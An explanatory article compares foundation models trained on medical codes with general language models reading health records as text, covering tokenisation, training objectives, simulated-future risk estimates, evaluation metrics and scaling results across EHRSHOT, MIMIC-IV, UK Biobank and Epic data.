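# Models trained on medical codes and general language models for health records: accuracy, data needs and transfer

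## How a patient's record becomes input for a model

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital history of a patient's care. Part of it is free text, such as doctors' notes and radiology reports. The rest is a list of dated entries in standard codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. Researchers use the coded part to predict, for instance, which patients will die in hospital or be readmitted within a month of going home.

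For a long time, the usual method was to count the codes in each patient's history and fit a classifier to the counts. Two newer methods start from a large neural network already trained on other data. One uses a code-sequence model, which is trained from scratch on the coded histories of many patients, sometimes millions. The other uses a general language model of the kind behind chatbots, which receives the record written out in words.

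### Codes, local codes and OMOP

Health records use several code systems. The World Health Organization's ICD covers diagnoses, and a US extension covers hospital procedures. SNOMED CT is a much larger catalogue of clinical terms, arranged from general to specific. LOINC identifies laboratory tests and types of document, RxNorm identifies drugs, and CPT identifies the visits and procedures that American doctors bill for. In the Stanford lecture *Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Fries (2025) represents one emergency visit for sudden breathlessness as ten codes from four of these systems. The admission note becomes a LOINC code, which records that the note exists but not its contents.

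The same fact can have many codes. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, cite an English list with 768 SNOMED CT concepts for diabetes other than type 1, out of more than 360,000 concepts in use. Hospitals also add their own codes and names. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), in *PORTER*, counted 105,551 concepts in the local terminology of Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. After hospital staff mapped the same data to a common standard, 15,516 concepts remained, and only two event descriptions matched word for word between the two versions.

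Over 100 health systems use OMOP, a common data model that prescribes a set of tables (conditions, drugs, measurements, visits and so on) and a standard vocabulary for each. A hospital whose laboratory calls a potassium test "K-SER" writes a rule that converts K-SER to the LOINC code for potassium. Researchers can then run the same program on that hospital's data and on another's.

Converting records to a common format loses some information. Kohler, Boscá and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging openEHR and OMOP*, mapped 198 record templates from openEHR, another open standard, to OMOP. They found no standard concept for 8.59% of the main identifiers, so these became concept 0, meaning unknown. Other entries lost detail. Doctors can split New York Heart Association class III heart failure into IIIa and IIIb, but the vocabulary has no codes for the subtypes, so both became class III.

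### One patient, written two ways

Ruth, an invented patient, is 66. In March her doctor diagnoses high blood pressure, checks her potassium and prescribes lisinopril, which can raise potassium. Six months later she goes to an emergency department. Her potassium is now 5.8 mmol/L, which is too high and can disturb the heartbeat, so the staff take an electrocardiogram.

| Date | Clinical event | Code | Value |
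|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | Essential hypertension | SNOMED/59621000 | |
| 4 March 2024 | Potassium test | LOINC/2823-3 | 4.2 mmol/L |
| 4 March 2024 | Lisinopril 10 mg tablets | RxNorm/314076 | |
| 9 September 2024 | Emergency department visit | CPT4/99284 | |
| 9 September 2024 | Potassium test | LOINC/2823-3 | 5.8 mmol/L |
| 9 September 2024 | Electrocardiogram | CPT4/93000 | |

A neural network takes its input in tokens, the smallest units it handles. For a code-sequence model, the natural choice is one token per event. Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHRSHOT*, did this for CLMBR-T-base, a model that they trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients and that serves as the usual representative of its kind. Test results need an extra step because they come with a number. The Stanford group sorted the results of each test into ten equal-sized bands and gave every combination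 of test and band its own token. With invented cut-offs for the bands, Ruth's record becomes:

`SNOMED/59621000` `LOINC/2823-3/4.1–4.3` `RxNorm/314076` `CPT4/99284` `LOINC/2823-3/4.9+` `CPT4/93000`

The six events become six tokens, but extreme values lose precision. In the Stanford test data, only about 1.5% of potassium results exceed 5.5 mmol/L. If the pretraining data look similar, the top band starts well below that level, and Ruth's result of 5.8 gets the same token as a life-threatening 7.5.

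A model trained on medical codes has a fixed vocabulary, the closed list of tokens it learned. The vocabulary of CLMBR-T-base has 65,536 entries. Wornow and colleagues dropped the less informative codes to keep the list manageable. The model cannot process a code that is missing from the list, which becomes a serious problem at other hospitals.

Other code-sequence models split the record into smaller pieces. ETHOS breaks diagnosis and drug codes into meaningful parts, uses a separate token for the range a test result falls in, and inserts tokens for the time between events. Ruth's record would come to perhaps ten or twelve tokens. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) applies this scheme to patients from MIMIC-IV, a large Boston dataset, and reports a median of 337 tokens per patient in the training set and a maximum of 221,352.

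The alternative is serialisation, which means writing the coded record out as plain text. Gupta and colleagues replace every code with its official description, round numbers to one decimal place and state the time that passes between events. In roughly that style, and leaving out her age and sex, Ruth's record reads:

> Essential hypertension; Potassium [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma 4.2 mmol/L; lisinopril 10 MG Oral Tablet; 6 months; Emergency department visit; Potassium [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma 5.8 mmol/L; Electrocardiogram complete

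This version of Ruth's record has 230 characters. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, equate 8,192 tokens with about 32,000 characters, or just under four characters per token. At that rate, the record takes about 60 tokens, ten times as many as the coded version. The exact number depends on how a model splits words, and drug names and digits tend to break into many pieces. Gupta and colleagues measured a median of 7.41 tokens per event on MIMIC-IV, which would be about 44 tokens for six events. Ruth's record takes more mainly because LOINC's official name for a potassium test is so long.

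The average patient in the Stanford group's published dataset has 6,174 events, or about 46,000 tokens at 7.41 tokens per event. Most of these experiments allow fewer, so researchers have to shorten the records. Gupta and colleagues keep the most recent events that fit into 16,000 tokens. Hegselmann and colleagues stop at 8,192 tokens and list only the latest occurrence of each code, without dates. Keeping only the latest occurrence removes Ruth's March potassium result of 4.2, so her input no longer shows that her potassium rose after she started lisinopril.

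A coded record differs from ordinary text in its order and timing. Ruth's three March entries have the same date, so their order is partly arbitrary, and half a year can pass between one entry and the next. Timestamps can also be too early, so Wornow and colleagues moved billing codes to the end of the visit in which they appear. Otherwise, a diagnosis could reveal the answer to the model before it makes its prediction.

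Conventional methods avoid most of these questions by giving the model one row of counts per patient. Ruth's row would have a 2 for potassium tests and a 1 for each of her other four codes. In the version that Wornow and colleagues use, every code also adds to the count of its parent categories, so a rare, specific diagnosis also counts as a case of something more common. The classifier is often gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees.

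### From record to prediction

In pretraining, a model learns from unlabelled records by predicting one part of a record from the rest. Given Ruth's first three tokens, a code-sequence model predicts the fourth, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely. General language models learn the same way from ordinary text, and continued pretraining extends this to serialised health records.

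The model's useful output is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a code, a sentence or a whole patient. CLMBR-T-base condenses Ruth's history into 768 numbers. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the language model that Hegselmann and colleagues mainly used, produces 4,096.

To predict a specific outcome, researchers need past cases labeled with what happened. In one Stanford task, the model gets everything in the record up to the moment before a potassium result arrives, and the label is whether that result exceeds 5.5 mmol/L. Ruth's March test is a negative example and her September test a positive one.

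A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from these labels while the pretrained model stays fixed. It is usually a logistic regression, which computes the risk as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the embedding. Training finds only the weights w and the offset b.

Fine-tuning also trains the model itself on labelled examples of one task. This can take a lot of computing resources for a model with billions of weights. Gupta and colleagues therefore freeze the original weights and train small additional matrices, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

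Labels are often scarce, especially for rare diseases, and few-shot evaluation simulates this. In the Stanford protocol, the classifier trains on k positive and k negative examples, with k between 1 and 128, and another k of each are used to choose its settings. It is then tested on all held-out cases.

### How to score a prediction

Most comparisons report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model estimates the risk of high potassium for Ruth and four other patients:

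| Patient | Predicted risk | High potassium? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.70 | yes |
| Ben | 0.50 | no |
| Carla | 0.40 | no |
| Dev | 0.30 | yes |
| Emma | 0.10 | no |

Two patients have the outcome and three do not, which makes six pairs to compare. Ruth ranks above Ben, Carla and Emma, so all three of her pairs are ranked correctly. Dev ranks above only Emma. Four of the six pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.67.

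The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a ranking places true cases near the top. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking, note at each true case what share of the patients so far are true cases, and average these shares. The share is 1 out of 1 at Ruth and 2 out of 4 at Dev, so the AUPRC is 0.75. Chance level is the outcome's frequency, 0.4 in this example. In the test data of Gupta and colleagues, about 2.8% of hospital admissions end in death, so chance level is about 0.03 and a value that looks low can still be good. For the same reason, AUPRCs from datasets with different outcome rates are hard to compare.

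Some studies predict when an event will happen as well as whether it will, and they evaluate those predictions with the C-index. Like the AUROC, it compares pairs of patients. It is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the event first. It counts only pairs where that order is known, and the order can be unknown when a patient's records stop before the event, which is called censoring. For example, a patient who died in month 3 can be paired with one who was still alive when the records ended in month 12, but not with one whose records ended in month 2, because that patient may have died first.

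All three measures depend only on the ranking. If every risk in the table were divided by ten, the measures would stay the same, but the predicted risks would add up to only 0.2 cases among these five patients, when there are two. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur, and it matters whenever a doctor acts on the predicted risk itself. In the original table, the average predicted risk and the observed rate are both 0.4, which suggests good calibration, though five patients are too few to show much.

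Researchers often summarise calibration by a slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low. Researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, which is 0.20 for the table. A lower Brier score is better, but it reflects both calibration and ranking, so the model with the lowest score may not be the best calibrated.

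### The data behind most comparisons

Wornow and colleagues released the EHRSHOT dataset along with CLMBR-T-base. It contains records of 6,739 adult patients from Stanford, with 41.6 million clinical events and 15 prediction tasks. Three tasks concern hospital operations, such as readmission within 30 days, five concern laboratory results, six concern new diagnoses in the following year, and one concerns findings on chest X-rays. The dataset is especially valuable because it follows patients through all departments over many years. The researchers left out clinical notes and images for reasons of privacy or effort.

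EHRSHOT also doesn't have a normal mix of patients, because the researchers selected them so that rare outcomes would be common enough to study. Of its 7,011 labels for pancreatic cancer, 264 are positive, a far higher share than an ordinary hospital would see. Predicted risks that look well calibrated on EHRSHOT may therefore be too high elsewhere. Even with this selection, the test set for coeliac disease has only 13 patients with the diagnosis, so differences between models on that task are mostly noise. EHRSHOT also comes from the same hospital system as CLMBR-T-base's pretraining data, which may favour that code-sequence model, although its developers kept the test patients out of pretraining.

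MIMIC-IV comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and is far larger, with about 365,000 patients in the version that Gupta and colleagues used. They predict death and readmission, both for intensive care and for the hospital as a whole. The dataset includes only patients who came through the emergency department or intensive care, and it has little on their lives outside the hospital. EHRSHOT has on average 95 times as many visits per patient. To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV's curators shifted every patient's timeline and disclose the true period only to within three years, which makes it hard to test whether a model trained on patients from earlier years still works on those from later years.

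UK Biobank is a study of about 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. Hegselmann and colleagues used 387,464 of them, with linked records from general practitioners and hospitals that they had mapped to OMOP. The tasks are to predict hospitalisation, death and 23 diseases from the day each person joined. Of the three datasets, this is the only one from outside the United States and the only one with large-scale records from general practitioners. About 94% of the participants are white. The researchers could not harmonise the laboratory values and left the numbers out, so Ruth's potassium result of 5.8 would appear at most as a test with no result.

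*The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 84 clinical models published before March 2023. Of these, 34 were trained on patients' timelines and 50 were language models trained on clinical or biomedical text. The review excluded general-purpose language models because they tended to do worse on specialised tasks. General models have improved a great deal since then, and a hospital can now download one that was never trained on patient records and give it a patient's history in plain English. This raises the question of whether models used for clinical prediction should be pretrained on patients' codes or on general text.

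## The case for pretraining on medical codes

A doctor who prescribes lisinopril usually orders a potassium test some weeks later, and a very high result often leads to an electrocardiogram the same day. Advocates of code-sequence models argue that much of what predicts a patient's future is the order and timing of such events. A model trained on millions of coded histories can learn these patterns without reading the names of the drugs or tests.

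Codes also take up little of a model's context window. At one token per event, a window of 8,192 tokens holds the whole history of the average patient in the Stanford dataset. Less than a fifth of that history would fit if it were written out as text.

Models trained on medical codes can also be small. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, argue that a model trained only on medical events can work with fewer tokens and fewer parameters (the adjustable weights of a network) because it doesn't have to store grammar or facts about anything outside the record. Many recent code-sequence models have between 20 and 170 million parameters, against 8 billion for the language model that Hegselmann and colleagues mainly used. Fries, who worked on several of the Stanford models, says in a set of slides that pretrained models learn new tasks from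 few labelled patients, and that a hospital adapting another hospital's model needs up to 90% less pretraining data than one starting from scratch.

### From event to token

The simplest scheme gives every code one token and ignores measured values. The original CLMBR, which Stanford researchers published in 2021, worked this way. *Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026) points out that it took in orders for laboratory tests but not the results. It would represent Ruth's potassium tests in March and September with the same token.

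Later models include binned test results. CLMBR-T-base combines the test and its bin in one token, while ETHOS puts the bin in a second token. Using a second token keeps the vocabulary small because all tests share the same few bins, but the model then has to learn that "top tenth" suggests a danger to the heart when it follows potassium and failing kidneys when it follows creatinine.

*Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 74 prediction tasks, after pretraining them on the records of two million patients at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Some models used fused tokens, which combine a medical code and its value, while others gave the code and value separate tokens. Fused tokens did better on 73 of the tasks and needed 39.5% less computation because the sequences were shorter, but the average gain in AUROC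 was only 0.008. When the researchers removed all values and kept only the codes, the two schemes did equally well. Restoring the values improved only the fused scheme. Its advantage remained when the histories were cut to the same number of events, so it did not come from fitting more history into the context window.

Lee and colleagues found larger gains among adults in MIMIC-IV, where they trained 28 models and tested them on 30 outcomes. With fused tokens, the AUROC for death in hospital rose from 0.891 to 0.915, and the AUROC for a stay of more than a week rose from 0.763 to 0.788. The comparison isn't perfectly even because the larger vocabulary added about 11 million parameters. The researchers also trained each model only once.

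Of the bin counts tried, ten per lab test worked best overall. Going from ten to 100 bins expanded the vocabulary to 83,927 tokens, adding nearly 25,000 that never occurred in the training data. Potassium results are rounded so coarsely that 100 bins collapsed to 28. Finer bins did help predict some extreme outcomes. For dangerously low sodium, 20 bins with boundaries at the edges of the normal range raised the AUROC by 0.073 over the baseline of ten bins and split tokens.

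Epic, an American supplier of health-record software, has moved to finer bins. Its first models put each test's results into ten equal bins. Its newest, described in *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), uses 30 bins with boundaries spaced along a bell curve, so the extremes get many bins with few results in each. The top tenth of results, which used to share one bin, now spreads over about nine. Ruth's 5.8 would probably no longer get the same token as a life-threatening 7.5. The new model's errors in predicting cholesterol and long-term blood sugar are 18% to 46% lower than its predecessor's, but it is also four times larger and sees more kinds of data, so the finer bins may explain only part of the improvement.

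Epic can use 30 bins because it splits each result into one token for the test and another for the bin. A thousand tests and 30 bins then need 1,030 tokens, compared with 30,000 if each combination is fused into a single token. Splitting may also do less harm to Epic's model than to one trained on a single hospital's data, since Guo and colleagues suspect that fusion helps mainly when there is too little data for the model to learn how tests and bins combine. Neither of the 2026 tokenisation studies tested this at close to Epic's scale.

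A token's position in the sequence matters too. Epic's first models placed a test result at the time of the blood draw, although the laboratory might report it hours later. The newest model gets a token for the test at collection and the value only when the result comes back, so its input never includes a value before the doctor could have seen it. Guo and colleagues similarly used separate events for the order, the collection and the result, which raised the average AUROC by 0.007 but took 35.6% more computation.

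### How time enters the sequence

There are three common ways to handle the half-year gap in Ruth's record. Developers can give the model only the order of events, add a token for the gap, such as "six months", or represent the gap in the position numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all these models, numbers its tokens to keep track of their order. Developers can replace these numbers with the patient's age in days, which puts Ruth's lisinopril and her emergency visit 189 positions apart instead of one.

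Age-based positions beat time tokens on 71 of the 74 tasks in the Toronto study, but they beat order alone by only 0.003, and time tokens did slightly worse than order alone. In MIMIC-IV, Lee and colleagues got their best average results with order alone, and leaving out the time tokens shortened the sequences by about 11%.

These results count against the claim that timing carries much of the information. However, both studies mostly tested predictions about what happens during a hospital stay. The MIMIC-IV models used only the first 24 hours of each admission, and the typical child in the Toronto pretraining data has a record that spans a single day. Gaps of months or years may matter more for predicting a chronic disease, but neither study tested that.

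A model that simulates a patient's future must explicitly generate the time between events as well as the events themselves. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a simulated readmission falls within 30 days.

### What the models learn to predict

The early models took their training objective from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. BEHRT, trained on 1.6 million patients, and Med-BERT, trained on 28 million, learn to fill in medical codes instead. Developers hide some of the tokens, often 15%, and train the model to predict them from the rest. If they hide lisinopril in Ruth's record, the model can use the diagnosis of hypertension before it and the high potassium after it. This teaches the model which codes tend to occur together. But the training task doesn't quite match the task of predicting a real patient's future, because the model can then use only what is already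 in the record.

CLMBR predicts forwards, as chatbots do. For a record with tokens x₁ to x_L, the loss that training reduces is

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1}),

where the sum runs over all positions i in the record, and p_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model sees Ruth's hypertension and her potassium test and gives lisinopril a probability of 0.05. That position adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.2, it adds only 1.6. The training data for the original CLMBR came from 3.4 million patients. The patient embedding that goes into a linear probe is usually the model's internal state after the last event.

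However, a model can get very good at predicting the next code without learning much about the patient's coming year, because the next code is often uninteresting, such as another result from the same routine blood panel. MOTOR, also from Stanford and trained on 55 million patient records, instead predicts the time until each of many events. In the simplest version of the idea, the model gives a patient a constant rate λ for an event such as kidney failure. If the event happens after time t, the patient contributes log λ − λt to the quantity that training increases. If the record stops at time t without the event, the patient contributes −λt. With a rate of 0.1 per year, someone whose kidneys fail after two years contributes −2.5, and someone whose record ends after two years without kidney failure contributes −0.2.

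The second formula allows the model to learn from patients who move away or change hospitals, counting them as free of the disease only for the period the hospital observed them. MOTOR also lets the rates change over time, but developers must choose the list of events before pretraining.

Another option is to predict all the events of the next visit together, as Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues did in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (2025). They warn that chronic diagnoses recur from visit to visit, so any of these models can score well by predicting that a patient with diabetes will have diabetes again. A fair test has to separate first diagnoses from repeats.

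### Risk as a share of simulated futures

A model that predicts the next event can also simulate a patient's possible future. From Ruth's six tokens, it computes a probability for every possible seventh token. A program draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the record and runs the model again for the eighth, continuing until the simulated record reaches, for example, a year ahead. The program repeats this process to produce many simulated futures, and the estimated risk of an event is the share of them that contain it. If Ruth has a heart attack in 3 of 100 futures, her estimated risk is 3%.

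Pretraining on medical codes is appealing because one model can answer many questions without any labelled patients. *Foundation Model for Electronic Health Records* (Renc, 2025) describes how ETHOS used this approach to predict death, readmission, length of stay, a score for organ failure and the billing category of a hospital stay. Renc and colleagues then extended ETHOS into ARES, which simulates many futures for each patient to estimate their personal risks and explain the estimates.

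Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, gives each of more than 1,000 diseases a rate that depends on the person's history. These rates determine how likely each disease is to come next and how long the wait is likely to be. If hypertension has a rate of 0.06 a year and all diseases together have a rate of 0.3, hypertension comes next with probability 0.2, and the average wait for the next disease is a little over three years. Simulation is needed only to predict beyond the next disease. The model has about two million parameters. Shmatko and colleagues trained it on 0.4 million UK Biobank participants and tested it, unchanged, on 1.9 million people in Denmark.

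Epic's models work like ETHOS on a far larger scale. Epic called them Comet at first and later Curiosity.

Estimating a risk by counting the simulated futures that contain the event introduces sampling error. If the true risk is p and the model simulates n futures, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). For a risk of 2% and 100 futures, that is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, which is 70% of the risk itself. Even if the model's probabilities are perfect, about 13% of patients with a 2% risk will get an estimate of zero because none of their 100 futures contains the event. Another 14% will get an estimate of 4% or more.

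This noise also makes the ranking of patients less accurate. If one patient has a true risk of 2% and another has 4%, the second gets the higher estimate only about 73% of the time after 100 simulations each. They tie in 12% of cases, and the order is wrong in 14%. With 20 simulations, a common number in research, two thirds of patients with a 2% risk get an estimate of zero, and the smallest possible estimate above zero is 5%.

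More simulations help, but halving the error takes four times as many. Waxler and colleagues found that the benefit began to level off at about 64 simulations, to varying degrees, and that extra simulations most improved predictions of rare new diseases.

Some simulations of a patient's future reach their token limit before the end of the prediction period. Nagarathnam and colleagues extend these simulations a few times and discard any that remain unfinished. The discarded simulations tend to contain many medical events, so the patient is probably sicker in them than in most of the others, and the risk estimated from the remaining simulations could be too high or too low.

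### Asking the model directly

*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) avoids simulation by making the question part of the model's input. A query consists of a code and a time window, for example "hospital admission, within 30 days of discharge". It can also include conditions, such as the patient not dying in the meantime. The model reads the patient's history and the query once and returns a probability.

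In pretraining, the researchers pick a random patient, a random moment in the record, and then a random series of windows. For each window, the model predicts whether each code in the vocabulary will occur, and the labels come from the rest of the real record. The predicted probability of code c is 1 / (1 + e^−(h·e_c + b_c)), where h is the model's state after reading the window, e_c is the code's embedding and b_c is an offset. A linear probe uses the same formula, but here the weights come from the code's embedding, so answering a new question requires no further training.

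EveryQuery has 22 million parameters, and its training took 135 minutes on one graphics processor. The comparison model has 102 million parameters, generates possible futures for a patient and bases each prediction on 20 of them. EveryQuery had the higher AUROC on all 38 tasks in MIMIC-IV, with an average gain of 14.3%, and on 94 of 100 tasks at a large academic medical center, with an average gain of 12.7%. On a third, much smaller dataset, its 1.6% gain was not statistically significant. EveryQuery also needed about 580 times less computation per prediction.

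The advantage was largest for rare outcomes, as expected when the alternative estimates probabilities by counting simulated futures. At the academic center, EveryQuery's AUROC for death within a year was 0.921, against 0.855 for simulation. For common events, simulation sometimes did better. EveryQuery scored 0.662 on emergency visits in the next 30 days, against 0.762 for simulation, and was barely better than chance on outpatient visits in the next year. The comparison also somewhat favors EveryQuery because it used only 20 simulations per patient. Running several hundred might close part of the gap, but would take even more computation. The evaluation did not include ETHOS or Epic's models.

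### Does it pay to scale up?

Epic ran by far the largest experiment, using its Cosmos database, which pools the records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems. Waxler and colleagues selected 118 million adults with regular visits, whose histories contain 115 billion events, encoded as 151 billion tokens. They trained models of 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, all with a vocabulary of only 7,105 tokens.

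They tested the models on 78 tasks, with no training on any of them. For comparison, they trained regressions, gradient-boosted trees and transformers separately for each task, on up to five million labelled histories, and took whichever did best. That is a demanding standard. The largest Epic model met it on most tasks, though not on all:

| Group of tasks | Largest Epic model against the best task-specific model |
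|---|---|
| Outcomes after a change of diabetes treatment | Higher AUROC on most tasks |
| Outcomes after a change of cholesterol treatment | Lower AUROC on every diagnosis |
| Outcomes after a change of blood pressure treatment | Equal or higher AUROC on 6 of 10 |
| Acute episodes of a known chronic disease | Higher AUROC on 4 of 5 |
| First diagnosis of a disease within two years | Higher AUROC on 1 of 6, higher AUPRC on all 6 |
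| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC 0.770 against 0.717 |

Waxler and colleagues could not explain the poor results for cholesterol patients. The small number of simulations is a likely cause of the poor results for first diagnoses. Each of these diseases affected fewer than 1.5% of patients, and the model simulated 60 futures per patient, so even someone with a 1.5% risk would get an estimate of zero about 40% of the time.

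Larger models almost always did better. Before the main training runs, the researchers trained many small models to find how many parameters and training tokens were best for a given amount of computation C. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.520 and the best number of tokens as C^0.512, so both should rise by about 43% when the computing budget doubles. The exponents for language models are nearly the same. But the medical models seemed to need about 1,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 20 for language models, which suggested that medical data could support only small models.

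After improving the training settings and shuffling the data better for the new Epic model, Nagarathnam and colleagues repeated the analysis on the richer records and estimated that a model needs about 75 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, one pass through their 320 billion tokens could support a model with 4.3 billion parameters, compared with about 320 million at the old ratio. The new model also covers 49 million children and can predict death.

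The newer model predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.799, against 0.772 for its predecessor. Its average error in predicting the length of a hospital stay was only slightly lower, at 2.77 days against 2.85, though the older model was given the main diagnosis and the newer one was not. The two predicted first diagnoses about equally well, but the newer one did slightly worse on asthma. Outside the laboratory values, these gains are modest for a model that used more than twice the training computation and a much richer record.

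Epic employs most of the researchers behind both studies. The test patients are a random sample from the same database and years as the training patients, so the results don't show how the models would do on later years or outside the participating health systems. The billion-parameter model often flagged the correct liver, bile duct or pancreas disease in the year before doctors recorded it, but Waxler and colleagues note that it may have been relying on the tests doctors order when they already suspect a disease.

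A much smaller study casts doubt on whether larger models always perform better. Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, used data from 2.3 million patients at 32 Japanese hospitals. They kept only codes that occurred at least 10,000 times, leaving 936 diagnoses and 994 drugs. They pretrained five models, with 2.2 million to 101 million parameters, to predict masked codes, and then fine-tuned each on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled patients.

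Pretraining loss fell with every increase in model size, but predictions did not keep improving. For new prescriptions of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain, the model with 11 million parameters did best. It took 54 hours to pretrain, while the largest model took 232. For new diagnoses of hypertension and chronic kidney disease, the models with 32 million or 101 million parameters did best. The researchers suggest that prescriptions follow guidelines, which makes them regular enough for a small model to learn.

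For each task, the best of the five pretrained models had a higher AUPRC than gradient-boosted trees on code counts. But the researchers picked the best model size separately for each task, which gave the pretrained models five chances to beat the trees.

The Japanese results and Epic's are compatible. The typical Japanese record in this study has 22 diagnosis and drug codes and no test results, so a larger model has little more to learn from it. Epic's records average about 1,700 tokens and include laboratory results, procedures and, most recently, blood pressure and weight. How much a larger model helps seems to depend on how much each record contains as well as on the number of patients. A hospital with only billing codes would probably gain little from a billion-parameter model.

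### Whose records the model learns from

Developers often judge pretraining by the loss on held-out records. This worked well at Epic, where a lower loss went with better predictions on nearly every task that Waxler and colleagues tracked, across model sizes and stages of training. But the loss is an average over tokens, so long records, which contain most of the tokens, affect it most.

Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, studied how patients' records are combined into training sequences. ETHOS and some other models join all patients' records end to end and cut the result into windows of equal length. A patient with 10,000 tokens then has 100 times as much influence on training as a patient with 100. A window can also contain the end of one patient's record and the start of another's, so the model treats the first patient's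 history as relevant context for the second.

The researchers trained models of about 50 million parameters on MIMIC-IV and estimated risks from 20 simulated futures. Preventing the models from attending across patient boundaries helped a little. Weighting each patient in proportion to M^α during training, where M is the patient's number of tokens to predict, helped more. Setting α to 1 gives every token equal weight, while setting it to 0 gives every patient equal weight. The best value was 0.8, which gives a patient with 10,000 tokens about 40 times the weight of a patient with 100.

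Together with sorting the records by length, this raised the average AUROC over four tasks by 0.6% and the AUPRC by 2.7%. The F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose by 9.3%. The method also helped on average in four other settings, including new models trained on other hospitals' data, but in one of these settings the F1 score for readmission to intensive care fell from 0.411 to 0.343.

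The loss on held-out records was lowest at α = 1, but predictions there were clearly worse. In one series of runs, the average AUROC was 0.834 at α = 1 and 0.861 at α = 0.8. Loss is therefore a reasonable guide for comparing models of different sizes on the same mix of patients, as Epic did, but a poor one when developers change the mix.

### Data access and closed vocabularies

The most common objection to pretraining on medical codes is that few institutions have the data. Epic makes Cosmos available only to health systems that contribute to it, and Stanford has not released the records used to train CLMBR-T-base. A researcher without access to a large hospital's database is mostly limited to public datasets such as MIMIC-IV.

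The other objection is that the vocabulary is fixed. When Guo and colleagues applied the vocabulary from the Toronto children's hospital to MIMIC-IV, 69.8% of the events had no matching token. EveryQuery has the same restriction, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that a text encoder, which turns a code's description into an embedding, might remove it.

A closed list also tends to leave out rare codes, because developers drop those that seldom appear in the data. Epic's first models covered only the 1,500 most common procedures. The newest includes every procedure with at least 10,000 recorded instances, which added stem cell transplants. A drug that reaches the market after pretraining also has no token of its own. Epic reduces this problem by splitting each drug code into parts for its therapeutic group, chemical subgroup and substance, so a new blood pressure drug could at least share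 the tokens of its group.

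## The case for general language models that read the record as text

A model that reads text can process the name and description of a new drug that has no token in a code-sequence model's vocabulary.

The main argument for text-based language models is that they have already learned what medical words mean. Qwen3, the Alibaba model family used in most of the experiments by Hegselmann and colleagues, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of general text, while CLMBR-T-base was trained on about 1.8 billion clinical events. The fact that lisinopril can raise potassium does not appear in Ruth's record. A code-sequence model can learn it only from the records of many patients who took the drug, but a general model's training text probably includes it many times, in textbooks and leaflets.

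A text-based model can also read any code that has a description. In UK Biobank, only 16% of the distinct codes had an equivalent in CLMBR-T-base's vocabulary, but Hegselmann and colleagues could give the rest to their language model as words. Descriptions aren't always available, though. Even for the Stanford data, the researchers had to add their own lists of names for procedures and vaccines, and they left out the codes for care sites and tumour types because they found no useful descriptions.

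The codes need to be translated into words because general models are poor at reading them directly. *EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2026) tested 11 general models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, on mapping clinical codes. The typical AUROC was between 0.5 and 0.6, close to chance.

General language models don't need private records for pretraining, and a hospital can download one that is already trained. They can also read free-text notes, such as the admission note that became a single LOINC code in the Stanford lecture's example.

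### Asking, embedding and fine-tuning

The simplest method is to ask. The prompt contains the record and a question, such as whether the patient's next potassium result will exceed 5.5 mmol/L, and tells the model to answer Yes or No. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. If ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the logits of the two answers, the estimated risk is

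p = e^(ℓ_yes) / (e^(ℓ_yes) + e^(ℓ_no)).

If the logits are 1 for Yes and 3 for No, the risk is 12%. The model doesn't have to generate text, so one pass over the record is enough. Hegselmann and colleagues also summed the probabilities of variants such as "yes" and "Yes." before comparing the two answers.

A model can instead write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Each response then ends with a one-word answer, so estimating a risk requires many responses. Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, sampled ten answers per patient and used the share that were Yes as the risk estimate. Their estimates therefore come in steps of ten percentage points and have the same kind of sampling error as risks counted from simulated futures. Researchers can also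 put a few solved cases in the prompt, which is called in-context learning and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

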